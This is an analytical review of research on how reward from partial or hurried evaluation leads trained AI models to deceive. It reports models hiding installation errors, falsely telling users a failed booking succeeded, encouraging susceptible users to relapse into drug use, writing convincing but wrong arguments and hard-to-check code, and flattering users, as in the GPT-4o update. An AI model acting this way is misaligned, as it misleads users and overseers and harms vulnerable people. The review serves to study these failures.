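Raters have to guess about any part of the work they don't see, and training can exploit their guesses. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assuming that the system has full information while the rater sees only some observations, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what happened and compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF then produces whatever behaviour the rater judges most valuable.

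Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong, both relative to the best possible behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the system's work by more on average, and the judged value rises. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the work by less on average, but the true value falls because the system gives up too much to make a good impression. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

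Their theorem is that if RLHF settles on a behaviour that isn't truly the best, and the best behaviour doesn't have the highest judged value, the result must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The main step of the argument is short:

judged value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

If RLHF doesn't settle on the best behaviour, the behaviour it settles on has a higher judged value and a lower true value than the best one. So either its average overestimate is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its average underestimate is smaller, which is overjustification. The theorem doesn't imply that partial observability always leads to a bad result, since RLHF may still settle on the best behaviour.

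In their main example, a system installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card. The drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The system can also suppress error messages by adding a short instruction to the command. The person dislikes hidden failures, so a failure without a message subtracts a further r.

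If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the system stopped after installing the drivers or tried to install CUDA and hid the failure. Suppose the installation works half the time, r is 1, and she thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a hidden failure.

| What the system does | True value | Judged value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
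| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training favours the third option, although the second is the best. Lang and colleagues show that hiding errors scores higher than logging them whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83 percent here.

The basic condition for a harmful trade, g > mc, gives the same threshold. Hiding a failure removes a visible loss of 5, which is g, and leaves a hidden loss of 5 + r, which is c. The rater counts the hidden loss only to the extent that she suspects it, so m is her level of suspicion. The condition becomes 5 > m(5 + r). The more she dislikes hidden failures, the less suspicion it takes to prevent them. At r = 20, the threshold is 20 percent.

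A suspicious rater reasons like hotel guests who assume the worst about an unpublished fee, but too much suspicion also does harm. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the system should stop after the drivers. A rater who is 90 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4 and an attempt that logs its errors at −2.5, which is the attempt's true value. Training therefore favours the attempt over stopping, which is really worth 1. This is overjustification, because the attempt's only benefit is to show that the system isn't hiding anything.

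A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could correct for those beliefs when fitting the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases, and it led to the best behaviour in three of them. In the fourth, the system still hid its errors. A successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the system has suppressed error messages, so their choices didn't contain enough information to value the two kinds of success separately. In practice, the developer would also have to estimate raters' beliefs, which may differ from one rater to another.

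### Unseen costs and concealed ones

A second example from Lang and colleagues helps distinguish unseen costs from costs that a system conceals. The system installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The log records a failed NumPy installation but not a successful one. The person would like NumPy, and an ordinary attempt to install it is worth making. But the log looks the same whether the installation succeeds or the system never tries.

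Training favours skipping NumPy if the rater is optimistic about a silent log, but if she is sceptical, it favours a long, detailed log that she doesn't want to read. The ordinary installation never has the highest judged value, because it looks no better than skipping NumPy when it succeeds and worse when it fails.

By their definition, hiding a CUDA error and skipping NumPy in front of an optimistic rater are both deceptive inflation. But the system that skips NumPy does nothing to the log. The rater doesn't see the omission and guesses at what the log doesn't show. In the CUDA example, logging the error and hiding it are equally likely to end in failure. They differ only in whether the failure appears in the log, and training favours hiding it. The system is then concealing the failure, and because the error message would have taken almost no effort to show, this is also the closest match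 to a shrouded attribute.

Training can reward concealment even when no new flaw is added. If an existing flaw reduces the work's value by c and a change lowers the rater's weight on that flaw from m to m′, the score rises by (m − m′)c. With c = 5, lowering the weight from 0.8 to 0.2 adds 3 points, although the work is no better. Training would favour the change even if it also reduced visible value by 2 units.

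Neither case requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues use a definition of deception based on the systematic creation of false beliefs, regardless of what the system intends. The two cases call for different remedies. A list of installed packages would expose the missing NumPy. To prevent concealment, the developer needs a record that the system can't alter, because otherwise further training may find another way to hide the failure.

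Wang and Huang conjecture that concealment becomes more attractive as systems grow more capable. They argue that extra effort on the task brings smaller and smaller gains, while the gains from making work harder to evaluate keep growing, so above some level of capability a system would divide its effort between the two. They say they haven't proved this, and the conclusion depends on how quickly the two gains change.

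### How a model in training differs from a firm

A hotel collects the money from a hidden fee, so it has a reason to raise the fee as high as it can, even if guests see no improvement. In training, nobody receives the accuracy that an answer loses, so a hidden flaw raises a model's score only if it brings a visible gain or hides a loss that would otherwise be visible. Hidden flaws should therefore grow less automatically in models than hidden fees do on bills. A flaw that is easy to avoid and doesn't affect how an answer looks may never get worse.

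On the other hand, the harm from each trade can be larger. When a hotel moves a dollar from the room rate to a compulsory fee, g equals c, so a guest who would have booked anyway is no worse off. When an answer trades accuracy for clarity, the loss need not equal the gain. One wrong dose in a medical answer could harm the user far more than its confident tone helped her.

Human workers also operate under rules that their contracts don't mention. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare reward functions to contracts that can't cover every situation, and point out that outside structures help fill the gaps in contracts between people. A builder whose contract covers only the completion date still has to consider reputation, colleagues and the courts. A reward model has no such support unless developers supply it. Pretrained models have learned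 from much writing about how people should behave, which may fill some of the gaps, but the theory doesn't establish how much of that learning survives further training.

The largest difference between the hotel market and AI training is who gains from revealing what people overlook. No rival hotel profits from teaching guests about hidden fees, a result known as the curse of debiasing. But a developer who learns what raters overlook can change the instructions, hire specialists or add an automatic check, and may end up with a better product.

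But the developer has to pay for the checks, and a shrouded attribute is by definition one that a company could reveal for almost nothing. An unread error message fits that definition, but a false claim that takes an expert an hour to check does not. The developer also sells to users, who may overlook the same errors as the raters. If they do, a company that makes its answers more accurate but less confident in tone could lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

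## What have training experiments found?

In theory, training on imperfect judgements could make a model's answers look better while they get worse. Several teams have trained models to see whether this happens. Most tested the trained models on people, but the feedback during training came from simulated raters, reward models or fixed rules.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They had people judge outputs from before and after the training. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, so they could count how often people approved wrong ones.

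### Three minutes to check an answer

For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), which takes roughly 15 minutes to read, but the raters had only three minutes. The 35 raters were hired through the freelancing site Upwork and were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programming tasks, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and they could run the program and write their own tests.

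These raters judged only the finished models and did not supply the reward during training. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one fitted to people's earlier verdicts on similar arguments and the other to Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming problems, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests, out of an average of 34. The researchers chose this rule after a pilot in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters.

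Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved more of them.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
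| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues summarise the last column as increases of 24.1 percent for questions and 18.3 percent for programs. These figures are percentage points, and both rates rose by about 60 percent from their starting values.

The raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71 and 90 percent of raters made more errors after training, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people didn't produce the result.

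The outputs had become harder to judge. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their made-up evidence was more convincing. The incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and some passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8 percent of the problem's full set. The program from the model before training had passed 58.3 percent of the full set but would often have failed the rater's first test. Hard-to-read code is a form of concealment because it reduces the weight a rater can give to its faults.

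Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the imperfect reward seems to have caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself, though a reward can be imperfect for reasons unrelated to raters.

### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the training setup. They had planned to build on the experiment, and noticed that their trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The model that Wen and colleagues released from before this stage of training already answered B 88.5 percent of the time.

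The training code turned out to cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o both the full and the shortened versions, and it classified 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but no part of the story.

Under these conditions, the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it. An argument could still earn a higher score by sounding more plausible. Accuracy therefore had a weight of zero, or close to it, but because of the developers' code rather than a rater's inattention. Even a hurried rater who has the passage can look up a quotation.

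Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup that used a general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had fallen from about 52 to about 50 percent in the original experiment.

When the new model was tested with the stories cut again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from the full stories. But accuracy no longer fell as the score rose, even with the information missing. The original decline, which was small, therefore depended partly on the older model or how it was prompted.

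The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human judging. Nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining errors were more convincing. Even if people's approval of wrong answers still rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would fall from about 24 to about 20 percent, because wrong answers became much rarer. Users would miss fewer errors overall, though each error would be harder to catch.

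The programming result is more reliable. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. But the reward, passing two easy tests, was openly described and based on what raters did. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model.

Wen's team has defended the missing information as part of the design. According to Chandna and colleagues, the team argues that human evaluators also work with shortened texts and limited information. The team also says that many companies still shorten texts in training. It maintains that the deception was unintended, but accepts that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

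The reply is partly persuasive, because nobody can check a long story in three minutes. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning these restrictions, and a developer who found them in a commercial system would probably fix them. The human results still describe what happened with these particular models, but for question answering they are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

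### Shopping advice before and after the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) by changing when the rater rated a chatbot's advice. In one version she rated it as soon as the conversation ended, and in the other she first learned how her purchase had turned out.

A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the raters in training. It played a customer who needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. A shop's chatbot had a list of prices and features for three products, but the customer couldn't see the features and had to ask. She talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and said which shop had served her better. In the hindsight version, before judging the shops, she learned whether the product she had bought met her requirement.

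Liang and colleagues scored each customer's real outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. If the two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the other scored 0.77.

Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but made real outcomes worse. A model based on Llama 2 ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average outcome of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase can score below zero, so at least 71 percent of these simulated customers must have made one. With training on hindsight ratings, average satisfaction was 0.41 and the average outcome was 0.18. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K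 resolution, although its list didn't specify the television's resolution.

Training a model based on Llama 3 only on shopping conversations also affected how well it recognised made-up answers. Its accuracy fell from 57 to 50 percent after training on immediate ratings, and was 58 percent after training on hindsight ratings. On a broader set of hallucination tests, average accuracy fell only from 44 to 43 percent after training on immediate ratings.

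Liang and colleagues then tried two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who shopped in one of ten scenarios.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average real outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

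Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the second one. The study didn't include an untrained chatbot, so it couldn't test whether ordinary training made the advice worse than it would have been without training. The evidence for that comes from the simulations.

Hindsight ratings didn't expose every loss. In a case that Liang and colleagues describe as a failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three machines had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings mentioned only the $950 machine and told her that it was the only suitable one. She bought it and got adjustable racks, but she learned nothing about the other machines, so she had no reason to mark the chatbot down for the extra $180. One example doesn't show how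 common this is, but the loss occurred where the theory predicts, in the part of the outcome that the rater still couldn't see.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested the RLHF models from Liang and colleagues on further tasks and reported a systematic shift towards indifference to the truth. Because it used the same models, it adds detail about what the training did but isn't an independent replication.

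### Singling out susceptible users

Developers can also train on feedback from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, which is free to collect. Users have a particular weakness as raters, because the model can learn about them from the conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, collected ratings of the new model, and repeated the cycle.

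In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give poor feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk them out of the trip. This closely resembles the hidden installation errors in Lang and colleagues' theory. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, likewise find that several forms of deception can emerge when evaluators judge AI agents mainly by their final results.

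Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. With bookings, this stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking when its tool failed. A user can eventually discover that she has no ticket, but she is less likely to discover why the chatbot discouraged her from travelling.

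A second setting resembled therapy. Users described a temptation, such as returning to drugs, and some gave positive feedback if the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the trained model encouraged those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions of the users didn't call them gullible.

A calculation helps explain why even a small group of susceptible users is enough for a chatbot to learn to treat them differently. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement earns 1 point from them and −1 from everyone else, while sound advice earns the reverse. If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, encouragement earns an average of −0.96 and sound advice earns 0.96, so training favours sound advice. A chatbot that can tell the users apart earns 1 from everyone by encouraging the susceptible users and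 giving the rest sound advice. The improvement from 0.96 to 1 is small, but nothing in the feedback counts against it.

Hotels in the model of hidden fees can't single out myopic guests, because they offer every guest the same prices. If enough guests are sophisticated, they therefore protect the myopic ones. In the therapy setting, the 98 percent of users who disliked harmful advice didn't protect the other 2 percent. They also didn't gain from the others' mistakes, as sophisticated hotel guests do.

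Paid raters are harder to target than users because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it. It can exploit only the weaknesses that raters tend to share. The comparison with myopic consumers therefore fits training on user feedback better than it fits ordinary RLHF.

Targeting also makes the problem harder to detect. With 2 percent of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of it.

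The experiment's users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them susceptible. It is good evidence that training can find and exploit a small group, but it can't establish how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. The susceptible users also read the harmful advice and liked it, rather than overlooking it.

### Winning sales from a simulated audience

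Firms might also train a model directly on whether its messages persuade customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments.

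Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the original product description, biography or news article. The table gives results for the second version of the training. Extra wins are the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, in percentage points above 50%. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to contain misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other tasks).

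| Task and model | Extra wins | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |

El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The 14 percent is the increase from 2.28 to 2.60 percent for Llama, or from about 23 to about 27 misleading pitches for 1,024 test products. A difference this small could easily be chance. El and Zou had GPT-4o check the messages three times, which tests how consistently it judges them but not whether a new set of messages would give the same result.

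By a rough calculation that treats each message as an independent sample, only one rise in the table clearly exceeds chance, the one in Qwen's social media posts. Llama's posts won more often but contained less disinformation. Across all the paper's measures, which also include populist language and encouragement of harmful behaviour, rates rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. This suggests a real tendency, but the comparisons share the same models and messages, so they aren't 20 independent tests.

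The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't tell whether a claim matched the product description. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the description didn't mention. An invention like this carries no penalty. Whether inventions become more common then depends on whether they tend to appear in pitches that customers like for other reasons, as Shapira and colleagues showed for features with no weight in the reward. The mixed results fit that account better than the idea that competition always erodes honesty. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose although it won hardly any more often.

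El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches, one from before Llama's training and one from after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over from simulated customers to real people. This test didn't measure whether people noticed false claims or whether the false claims helped to persuade them.

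### Did the raters overlook the flaws?

Training can fail to penalise a model's flaw because raters don't think to check for it, can't check for it, or don't mind it, or because the reward misrepresents their judgement. The supermarket experiment by Chetty and colleagues could isolate inattention because shoppers already knew about the sales tax and needed only a reminder. None of the training experiments isolated inattention as effectively.

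| Experiment | What supplied the reward | Why the flaw went unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, questions | Reward models that had no access to the story | The reward couldn't register accuracy |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | Two easy tests, based on raters' habits | Raters rarely wrote harder tests |
| Liang and colleagues, immediate ratings | Simulated shoppers | Shoppers didn't yet know the outcome |
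| Williams and colleagues, bookings | Simulated users | Users couldn't see the failed booking |
| Williams and colleagues, therapy | Simulated users | Some users liked the harmful advice |
| El and Zou, sales | Simulated customers | Customers had no product description |

The programming experiment comes closest to testing inattention. The students could have written harder tests, and the reward was based on easy tests like the ones they usually wrote. But lack of skill or time may have limited them as much as inattention, and the model was trained on a fixed rule instead of the students' own verdicts. Only ten students took part, and the increase in their error rates is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

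Liang and colleagues isolated a cause more convincingly, because they kept the rater and the task the same and changed only what the rater knew. But the cause they isolated was ignorance rather than inattention. A customer who can't see a television's resolution has to trust the chatbot, however carefully she reads its answer. This is partial observability, although Liang and colleagues stress that their customers mispredict a future outcome instead of missing an action that has already happened.

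Simulated raters make the cause harder to identify. A language model doesn't get tired or skip a paragraph to finish sooner, so its mistakes may differ from a hurried person's. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people in ten scenarios, and it preferred the same shop as the majority every time. This is encouraging, but even if the true rate of agreement were 90 percent, ten matches out of ten would happen about a third of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also warn that when a model acts as the judge, its own habits can enter the preference labels and pass to the model trained on them.

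More recent work with human raters has focused on the labels rather than the effects of training on them. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested raters for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's stated choice for the alternative, and the raters didn't detect the swaps. Reward models trained on labels with the resulting errors showed no visible change in the usual measures of their quality. A developer could therefore train on unreliable labels without any warning, but the experiment doesn't establish that the resulting assistant would hide more flaws.

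Someone who accepts a swapped choice may have had little or no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that identical content in the PRISM dataset received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests asking raters to judge the same item again. Repeated ratings could help separate a lack of preference from inattention, because a rater with no real preference will tend to give different answers on different days, while one who never checks dates may approve the same wrong date every time.

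## What do deployed assistants show?

Companies train commercial assistants partly on feedback from real people, whereas most of the training experiments used simulated raters. But companies change many things at once and publish little about those changes, so an assistant's behaviour can be consistent with the theory without confirming it.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

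A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

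For example, suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a plain one, and user feedback scores it 2 points above. The combined reward favours flattery once user feedback has more than a third of the weight. If two changes each shifted 20 percent of the weight to signals like user feedback, each would look safe on its own, but together they would reward flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the model to a small number of users and recorded their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used ChatGPT. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users seemed to like it.

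The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a trial that measures them, even if its answers have not improved.

It is less clear that users overlooked anything. They could read every word of the flattery, and some may simply have enjoyed it, like the simulated users who rewarded a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Or they may have judged one answer at a time, when a compliment does little harm, and missed the effect of being agreed with for weeks. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which supports the second explanation. In that case the ratings came too early to reflect the harm, as they did with the simulated shoppers who rated a chatbot before learning what they had bought.

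The thumbs signal may not have been the main cause either. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions a change in the system prompt as a possible cause. OpenAI removed much of the problem by editing the prompt, but that doesn't show the prompt caused it, because instructions can suppress a tendency that training created. OpenAI could separate the causes by retraining the model with one change left out at a time and testing each version with the old and new prompts. Neither post reports such a comparison. To find out whether users had liked the flattery or overlooked its drawbacks, OpenAI could ask them to rate the same conversations again some weeks later.

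### How Chatbot Arena adjusts for style

Leaderboards built on votes provide more data. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to its visitors' choices. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site estimated how much of a model's score came from the length and formatting of its answers. It added four terms to the usual formula:

log odds of A winning = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

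Here, s is a model's score, and each z measures the difference between the two answers in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold phrases. LMSYS estimates the scores and the style coefficients γ together from the votes. For each feature, it divides the difference by the sum of the two amounts and then normalises the result. As in salience theory, the same gap counts for less when both amounts are large. Before normalising, a 20-token gap gives a difference of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

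The coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for the three formatting features were between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual after normalising, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56 percent of votes against an otherwise equal answer. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

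The adjustment moved some models a long way. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS warns that these results are observational. Explaining the reasoning step by step can make an answer both longer and better, so an adjustment for length may remove credit that the answer deserved. The adjustment also removes only an estimate of what polish contributed, so it doesn't lower a model's score for false claims that voters miss.

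In 2025, Arena added emojis and tone to the list of style features. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a competing leaderboard, also found that users strongly prefer certain styles, including certain lengths and formatting.

### The specially tuned Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high score from Chatbot Arena. The score came from an "experimental" version that differed from the model Meta had released. The experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When Chatbot Arena tested the released model, it ranked 32nd.

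The site, then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often contained emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. It attributed reports of uneven quality to early problems with the software running the model.

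Style control moved the experimental model down three places, but it had ranked 30 places above the released one. Tone and emojis may explain some of that gap, since the experimental model also dropped when Arena adjusted for them. Meta's tuning might also have improved qualities that voters were right to value. Ranks also exaggerate small differences, because many models have nearly the same score.

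These rankings don't show that the experimental model was less accurate. Testing that would require giving both versions the same questions and checking the facts in their answers. If the experimental model made more false claims but still won more votes, that would be evidence of a harmful trade of accuracy for polish. If both versions made the same number of false claims, Meta had added polish without giving up accuracy.

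A developer can also optimize for votes without training on them, by testing several versions and keeping the most popular. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately before it released Llama 4, and argues that choosing the best score inflates a company's ranking. Arena replies that any developer may test several versions. It says the inflation is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks as new votes come in.

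Arena's figure covers only gains from luck, as when a company picks a version that happened to score well. A version that wins because voters like its style will keep winning as new votes come in. Arena says that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements", but this is true only if voters notice everything that matters. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena's business has an annualized run rate of $100 million.

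Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, restricts the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public. This prevents a company from having one model ranked and releasing another, but the company can still tune its released model to please voters.

### Would a more accurate model lose rank?

A developer that gave up some polish for accuracy might fail to win votes from its rivals, because voters would notice the lost polish but not the added accuracy. Similarly, the hotel with free add-ons couldn't win guests from rivals that hid their fees.

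The style coefficients give a rough idea of how many votes a developer could lose by shortening its answers. If its answers become shorter by one unit on Arena's scale, its log odds of beating an otherwise equal rival fall by 0.249, and its share of votes falls from 50 to about 44 percent. If voters give accuracy a weight of 0.2, the developer has to improve accuracy by about 1.25 units to make up for this. Fully attentive voters would choose an answer with that much extra accuracy 78 percent of the time. Because the weight of 0.2 is an assumption and the length coefficient is a correlation, this example shows how a developer could lose rank, not how much it would lose.

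Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with Arena data making up 0, 30 or 70 percent of it. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from Arena users, the copies' win rates against another model were 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent.

The copy trained on the most Arena data more than doubled its win rate on ArenaHard and lost only 0.6 points on MMLU, a knowledge test. Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, but a fall this small is weak evidence that appealing to voters reduces accuracy. It fits better with the idea that training for votes neglects some improvements. Arena also objects that another language model, rather than human voters, judged the ArenaHard answers. MMLU also doesn't measure how often a model makes things up in a long answer.

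Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. In one case, an answer with an invented detail about *The Wizard of Oz* had won. Someone guessing at random would disagree with about half of all decisive votes, so by Surge's standards, either these votes contained almost no information about quality or the sample was unusual.

The Claude models rose under style control, which might mean that voters had undervalued them for being plainer. Refusals may also have counted against them. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined votes between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted that Claude refused slightly too many requests, which voters can see and may have good reason to mark down.

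Researchers could help separate these explanations by having people vote between edited answers. They could take an answer with a factual error and write two corrected versions, one that changes nothing else and one that is also shorter and plainer. If the first version won few extra votes, voters would be underweighting accuracy. If the plainer version lost to the original, a developer who switched to accurate, plain answers would fall in the rankings. Researchers could also check facts in the 140,000 conversations released with LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* and include factual errors as a variable in the style-control formula.

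A developer can lose rank without losing customers. A user who learns that another assistant is more accurate can switch without giving up a subsidy, unlike a sophisticated hotel guest. Developers can also advertise their results on tests that check accuracy. The comparison with hidden fees is therefore stronger for a developer competing for votes than for one selling to customers who can check the work.

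Arena now relies on more than direct votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, since July 2026 it has offered rankings by reward models based on millions of user preferences. These models may repeat the voters' mistakes. In October 2026, Arena introduced an index of how often AI agents take unauthorized actions, make false attributions or deceptively report a task as complete, all of which voters could easily miss.

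### Code that passes its tests

In software, a program rather than a person can judge the code by running it and checking whether the results are correct. Fatigue and haste don't affect this check, but it doesn't measure anything the tests leave out, such as documentation or readability.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared software tests with full human review in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without showing the model the tests. The model's code passed the tests 38 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the model's submissions and found that all of them needed more work before the projects could accept them.

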